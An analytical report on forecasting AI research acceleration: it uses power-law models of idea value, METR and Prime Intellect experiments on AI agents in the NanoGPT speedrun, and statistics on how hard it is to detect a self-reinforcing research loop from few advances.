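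Extra draws can help much less when there is a limit on how valuable an idea agents can find. Suppose ideas follow a power law with an α of 1.5, and agents can't find any idea more than ten times as valuable as the least valuable one. The best of 100 draws is then typically 8.8 times as valuable as the least valuable idea, and the best of 10,000 is 9.99 times as valuable. The extra draws improve the best idea by about 13%, compared with 21.5-fold without the limit.

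The other assumption is that researchers can afford to test every idea they draw. Cheap AI labour lowers only part of the cost of a test. If experiments account for 80% of that cost, free labour allows 1.25 times as many tests on the same budget. The best idea would then improve by about 16% if α is 1.5, and by about 8% if α is 3.

Cheap labour helps more in small contests than in most AI research. The two speedrunners each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. Frontier developers may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before they know whether a new training method works.

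### What agents have found in the speedrun

In 2025, AI agents had trouble even reproducing improvements people had already found. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code behind earlier NanoGPT records and tested whether they could reproduce the next improvement. The best systems struggled even with detailed hints.

By April 2026, the contest's official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, and none introduced an idea new to the field. But one agent, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

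METR cautions that four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About a third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so four records picked at random from that period would have about a one in five chance of including no inventions. Nobody knows how much the agents' developers spent, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed the work.

In July 2026 METR tried a more controlled comparison using what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

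METR estimated the human work behind each record by combining its interviews with an AI system's estimates. A 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six agents starting from record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, for a horizon of $2,300. The gains that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

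At METR's assumed wage, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. People had put about 1,650 hours into the contest by then. The guess in the apple-picking note in March was that agents could match about a month of professional effort on such problems. The measured result was far lower, though record 78 already included some work by agents. The horizon also depends heavily on the cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% speedup costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs them $10,000.

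The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept, but called most of them "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He was more impressed by GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, which the agent found by measuring how long each part of a training step took.

METR's method suits problems with smooth progress, and METR says it works poorly if progress is lumpy. Progress on the speedrun has been smooth since record 19, with no single contribution exceeding 8%. The expenditure horizon is therefore good evidence about how cheaply agents make ordinary improvements, but little evidence about whether they could find an idea worth a hundred of them.

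### Searching for something new

Two experiments by Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for autonomous research, give more direct evidence on whether automated researchers can find new ideas. Both used a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change the optimizer and its settings but not the model. The aim is to reach the target accuracy in as few training steps as possible.

In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. They beat the human record of 2,990 steps by 60. But they depended on ideas that people were publishing during the experiment, such as an optimizer variant that Claude picked up after a restart. When the researchers allowed only ideas that passed a check for novelty, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

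The second experiment, in August, cut off internet access. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models. The runs started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and people had reached 2,600 by then. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, got to 2,726 after nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human result. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and almost all the models found the same successful ideas.

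We would expect this if models with similar training come up with much the same ideas. On this evidence, using 18 different models amounted to far fewer than 18 independent searches. Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty but couldn't tell whether it came from the models or from the contest, which rewards tuning.

The large gain from Fable 5 is consistent with METR's small ones. Prime Intellect started from an unimproved baseline, with many known methods left to rediscover, while METR started from a program that dozens of people had been refining for two years. Agents have done well where many easy improvements remain.

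Outside such contests, there is often no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by human researchers. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

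The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. The authors weren't neutral judges, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the questions. Two projects are also a small sample.

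The authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ones. The agents dropped these hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. It never returned to its more ambitious ideas and finished with almost two-thirds of its model budget unspent.

The best evidence that models can have new ideas comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hadn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the checked results turn out to be new and important, models' failures in AI research can't be explained by a general inability to have new ideas.

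Mathematics also fits the model of repeated draws best, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computation and no noise. A laboratory can make a huge number of attempts and keep the few that succeed. Some AI research is similar, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. A new architecture is much harder to check, and someone has to decide that it is worth trying at scale.

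### Research taste

Research taste is the skill of choosing which ideas to test and when to give up on them. In the model of repeated draws, it makes up for limited testing. Suppose someone has 1,000 ideas and can test only ten. If they choose at random, they get the best of ten draws. With perfect taste they get the best of 1,000, which is about 21 times as valuable if α is 1.5. If the ten they choose include the best idea only half the time, the average gain is still more than tenfold.

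Jones uses something like taste to explain how people cope with an astronomical number of recipes. People can reject most combinations, such as chicken ice cream, without making them. He compares this to chess grandmasters, who often find the best move while considering only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

Poor taste also wastes good ideas by rejecting them too soon. If weak experiments lead an agent to drop four out of five ideas that would have worked, it in effect loses four-fifths of its draws. With an α of 1.5, the best idea it keeps will typically be about a third as valuable as the best one it would otherwise have found. This is roughly what went wrong in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. Prime Intellect saw a similar mistake in May, when agents tested new optimizers without first adjusting the learning rate and abandoned some that might have worked.

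By August the stronger models were better at this. They repeated borderline experiments and went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier setup. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made things worse separately but helped together, and retrying an old idea late on saved 31 steps. The models had similar ideas to choose from, so much of the difference between them came from how they tested those ideas.

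Most takeoff models don't represent taste separately. In Eth and Davidson's model, progress depends on the total amount of research. Burtsev's *a*, the boost that AI gives to research, could include better choices of experiment, but he doesn't distinguish them from faster work. Cunningham and colleagues' measure of research productivity also combines the two.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, separates taste from the rate of experiments in the model it published in December 2025. It treats taste as the average value of the experiments researchers choose, and multiplies this by the rate at which they can run experiments. Better taste can then speed up research even if the number of chips stays fixed. The group also considers whether improvements in taste alone could sustain an acceleration.

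Average value per experiment is a reasonable measure of research taste if each success adds to the last, but less suitable if a few discoveries change what all later research can achieve. In that case, an agent that always picks safe experiments could score well for years without making any of those discoveries.

### Too few attempts to judge

On the pessimistic reading, agents are using up the easy ideas. Progress jumps with each new generation of models and then stalls, and the rare ideas still come from people. The failed search for novelty, the similar ideas across 18 models and the rejected papers all fit this reading.

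On the optimistic reading, the limit on what agents can achieve is rising quickly. After a day on Prime Intellect's August task, Opus 4.8 had closed 16% of the gap to the human record and Opus 5 had closed 36%. METR's horizons rose from zero for models released in August 2025 to thousands of dollars for models released less than a year later. If this continues, a limit measured in mid-2026 is weak evidence of what agents will be able to do in 2028.

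Breakthroughs are so rare among people that the two readings are hard to tell apart. Suppose Muon were the only breakthrough among the speedrun's first 77 records. If each agent record were as likely as a human one to be a breakthrough, four agent records would have about a 95% chance of including none. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 230 agent records.

The evidence that agents try similar methods is stronger because it doesn't depend on waiting for a rare event. If agents keep converging on the same few methods, a thousand copies will search little more widely than ten, however capable each one is. Different training or instructions might widen the search, but in Prime Intellect's experiments, requiring novelty produced new proposals and no improvements.

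Even agents that never find a deep idea could increase the number people find. One of the records that METR asked about took 16 hours, nearly all spent adjusting settings, which agents do well. If such work takes up half of a researcher's time and agents take it over, the researcher can pursue twice as many ideas. The best idea would then be about 1.6 times as valuable if α is 1.5, and 1.3 times as valuable if α is 3. METR hasn't yet measured how much people and agents achieve together.

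## What can be forecast when rare advances matter most

To predict takeoff from past AI research, a forecaster has to judge from a limited number of advances whether R, the average number of further advances each one leads to, is above 1. This is harder when a few advances lead to most of the later ones, because a small sample often misses those few.

### How much a few cases can show

Suppose contact tracers count how many people each of 30 cases infects, for a disease with an R of 2. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of their estimate of R is 0.26, and they will almost certainly find that R is above 1. If k is 0.1, the standard error is about 1.2, and they have a 19% chance of measuring an R below 1. With the same k and a true R of 0.8, they would have a 29% chance of measuring an R of 1 or more.

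The sample must be much larger when R is close to 1. Showing with 95% confidence that an R of 1.1 is above 1 takes about 420 cases if offspring counts follow a Poisson distribution, and about 5,100 if they follow a negative binomial distribution with a k of 0.1.

Another approach is to ask how strongly the same evidence favours one value of R over another. The table compares an R of 0.8 with an R of 2 after ten cases:

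| What the ten cases do | Poisson offspring | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None infects anybody | 160,000 to 1 for R = 0.8 | 21 to 9 for R = 0.8 |
| One infects 20 people, nine infect nobody | 560 to 1 for R = 2 | 1.7 to 1 for R = 2 |

If the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the chance that ten cases infect nobody is e^(−8) if R is 0.8 and e^(−20) if R is 2, so seeing this happen almost rules out an R of 2 in favor of 0.8. With a k of 0.1, the chances are 1 in 9 and 1 in 21. Someone who first thought the two values of R equally likely would then put the chance of 0.8 at 70%. It would take about 140 cases in a row that infect nobody to give evidence as strong as ten give in the Poisson case.

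The burst in the second row is just as uninformative. The measured average is exactly 2, but when k is 0.1, a disease with an R of 0.8 produces a burst like this about 60% as often as one with an R of 2.

If AI research is this uneven, forecasters can learn little about takeoff from a quiet period or from a single burst of linked advances. Suppose major design changes arrive at random, once every five years on average. The chance of seeing none in five years would be 37%, and the chance of seeing none would fall to 5% only after 15 years.

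### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

Even with perfect measurements of AI capability, the crossing itself could be hard to see. In Burtsev's model, a small gain in capability near the threshold grows or shrinks at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R_AI − 1) / (1 + vσ × R_AI × τ)

Here v is the speed of progress, σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, and τ is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research, which he sets at half a year. The rate is proportional to R_AI − 1, so it passes smoothly through zero at the threshold, R_AI = 1.

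In his second scenario, R_AI peaks at about 1.06, where v is about 0.04 a year and σ is 2.5. The formula then gives a growth rate of about 0.5% a year, and at that rate a small gain would take about 130 years to double. The loop stays above the threshold for about five years, during which the speed of progress changes by less than 2%, so a capability chart would show a straight line.

A strong loop is easier to see, but not immediately. In the fastest scenario, R_AI starts at about 3.7, yet the speed of progress takes almost three years to double. Human-like ability arrives less than two years after that. The number of years depends on the scenario's illustrative parameters, but the delay doesn't depend on chance or on k. A forecaster who waits for visible acceleration could lose more than half of the warning time.

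### Predicting the next record

Total progress can be much more regular than the individual advances behind it. In a large epidemic, total cases are much more regular than the number each person infects, unless the distribution of that number has a very fat tail. If research is similar, past totals should help to predict the next one.

Erdil and Sevilla tested this on machine-learning benchmarks. Their model uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how quickly improvements shrink, so it can make predictions for benchmarks with only three or four results. They left out the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, fitted the model to the rest, and compared its predictions with a simple rule that the record would not change. They did a similar test on video game records:

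| Test | Error measure | Predicting no change | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Average miss | 16.9% | 10.6% |
| Machine learning | Large misses count more | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Video games | Average miss | 0.77% | 0.59% |
| Video games | Large misses count more | 3.33% | 3.20% |

For machine learning, the model cut the average miss by 37% compared with always predicting no change. That rule is easy to beat, though, since every left-out result was an improvement. The model's 95% interval for any one improvement spans a factor of about 54, so if it predicts a 1% gain, the actual gain could plausibly be between about 0.14% and 7%.

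On the video game data, the model cut the average error by 23%, but it cut a measure that gives large errors more weight by only 4%. This is because a few very large improvements account for most of the second measure, and no model predicted them well. Erdil and Sevilla left trend breaks, where slow progress suddenly becomes fast, for later work. Only a few of their 25 games showed a break, and none clearly showed two, which is too little data to test a model of breaks.

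Their machine-learning data stop before large language models dominated the field, and the sizes of improvements may have followed a different pattern since.

### A steady index with one break

Aggregate indices of AI capability have been even more regular. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to their scores. The line rises 14 points a year, and no score was more than 2.2 points from it, or about eight weeks of progress.

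GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was not among the models used to fit the line, so it provides a small test. The line gave a score of 165.3 for the model's release date, with a 90% range of 162 to 171. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166. For the end of 2026, the line gives about 170, with a range of 166 to 176.

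An index makes progress look smoother partly because it averages over different skills. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, a difference of about five months of progress. The index also follows whichever company is ahead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that several leading laboratories were probably within months of one another, so when one has a poor year, another can set the record. The paper also extends its trend to October 2028, with the caveat that simple extrapolation ignores whatever drives the trend.

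The record-setting models aren't necessarily close to doing researchers' jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) evaluates six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which now lead the index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a five-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026, on a separate index with a different scale.

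The steadiness also has one large exception. Before reasoning models, the frontier of Epoch's index rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The forecast would have been almost 19 points too low, or about three years of progress at the old rate, even though the old trend had also been fairly regular.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the break in AI progress on four measures. On three of them, which mostly reflect programming and mathematics, performance jumped once when reasoning models arrived and then improved two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to about April 2024, five months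 before the first reasoning models, so the timing is uncertain even in hindsight.

The index has had one such break in about three and a half years, so the frequency of breaks is almost unknown, although the average size of the ordinary steps is well measured. If breaks come at random, the 95% range for their average frequency runs from one every 140 years to one every seven or eight months. The chance of another within two years could then be anything from about 1% to 96%.

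The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted results up to a year ahead. A pair of straight lines did best on the three accelerating measures, but several curves that bend upwards were also accurate. If progress were 14 points a year now and that rate rose by 2 points a year every year, a straight-line forecast would be only a quarter of a point too low after six months, which is less than the usual scatter, but 25 points too low after five years.

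### Does growth in computing power keep the trend steady?

One explanation for the steadiness is that laboratories have kept buying more computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

If each attempt is a random draw from the same distribution of ideas, and researchers make the same number of attempts every year, the wait for each new record is about 2.7 times as long as the last. Erdil and Sevilla found that waits in video games and machine learning were constant or grew slowly. We would expect such steady records if effort were growing rapidly, since quadrupling the number of attempts every year produces about 1.4 records a year indefinitely. But Erdil and Sevilla point out that someone free to choose both the distribution of ideas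 and the number of attempts can reproduce any sequence of records, so a good fit is weak evidence for this model.

The reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues offers more direct evidence. They estimate that, at a fixed budget of 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have cut the computation needed by only about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 30% a year. Measured as budgets grew, the gain was 3,360-fold, or about 110% a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than 60% of the apparent progress in algorithms therefore came from applying them with larger budgets. The 3,360-fold figure depends on the same long extrapolation as their estimate for the transformer, so the exact share is doubtful.

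Growth in training budgets doesn't easily explain the break in 2024, since those budgets had been growing rapidly for years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation, or about 20 months of budget growth at the usual rate. But laboratories also began to use much more computation for reinforcement learning and answering questions. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effects of these changes because they happened within a few months of each other.

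Rising computation therefore probably explains much of the regularity between breaks. This limits what the index can show about takeoff, which depends on whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips. The index could be steady whether the software loop is far below the threshold or close to it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats agreement between trends in computation, benchmarks and the length of tasks AI can do as grounds for more confidence in a forecast. This argument is weaker if the trends share a cause. If growth in computation drives the other two, a chip shortage would slow all three at once.

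### What would tell the cases apart

A family tree of advances would tell us more about how unevenly advances produce offspring than about whether R exceeds 1. Suppose researchers trace the offspring of 77 advances, the number of speedrun records METR classified, and R is close to 1. About 39 of the advances should have no offspring if k is 1, and about 61 if k is 0.1. Chance would typically change either figure by only about four, so this small sample could distinguish the two values of k. But if k is 0.1, the standard error of R would be nearly 0.4, too large to show whether R was above 1.

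Estimating the sizes of advances requires a different kind of data. Researchers would have to measure each advance at several budgets, because some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm could even make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers could test whether a few large advances dominate by tracking how the largest advance's share of the total changes as the sample grows. If sizes follow an exponential distribution, a sample 100 times as large reduces that share by a factor of about 50. If they follow a power law with an α of 1.5, the share falls by a factor of less than 5. The sample should include failed attempts, which published records leave out.

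The timing of advances could show whether they lead to one another. If advances were independent and arrived at a constant average rate, the variance in the number per period would equal the mean. Suppose instead that each advance led to 0.8 others on average, and that the periods were long enough for most chains to finish. The variance would then be about 25 times the mean if the number of advances each one led to followed a Poisson distribution, and about 185 times the mean if a few advances led to most of the others (a negative binomial distribution with k = 0.1). New chips or a surge in funding would also make advances cluster, so clustering would be better evidence of chains if it appeared among advances that build on one another but not among unrelated ones from the same months.

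Researchers could remove the effect of growing budgets by rerunning each year's best methods at several fixed levels of computation. Steady progress at every level would be evidence of a regular flow of ideas, while progress that was steady only as budgets rose would suggest that the steadiness came from spending. A slowdown in chip supply would be a natural version of this test.

None of these measurements shows directly whether the loop is amplifying itself. For that, Burtsev recommends measuring the terms of R_AI and the length of the development cycle. Researchers could estimate how much a better AI system raises research productivity by randomly assigning comparable teams to an older or a newer model, with the same computing budget, and repeating the experiment with each generation. If the gain per point of capability kept rising faster than research got harder, the loop would be approaching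 the threshold, perhaps before benchmarks showed any acceleration.

Current public data aren't good enough for most of these forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the evidence. Few systems had records of both their capabilities and the resources used to build them. New benchmark versions didn't always keep the old scale, and many results came from the same few sources. The audit proposes a common record of evidence that would let forecasters check which systems have data linking computation to capability and which conclusions depend on a single research programme.
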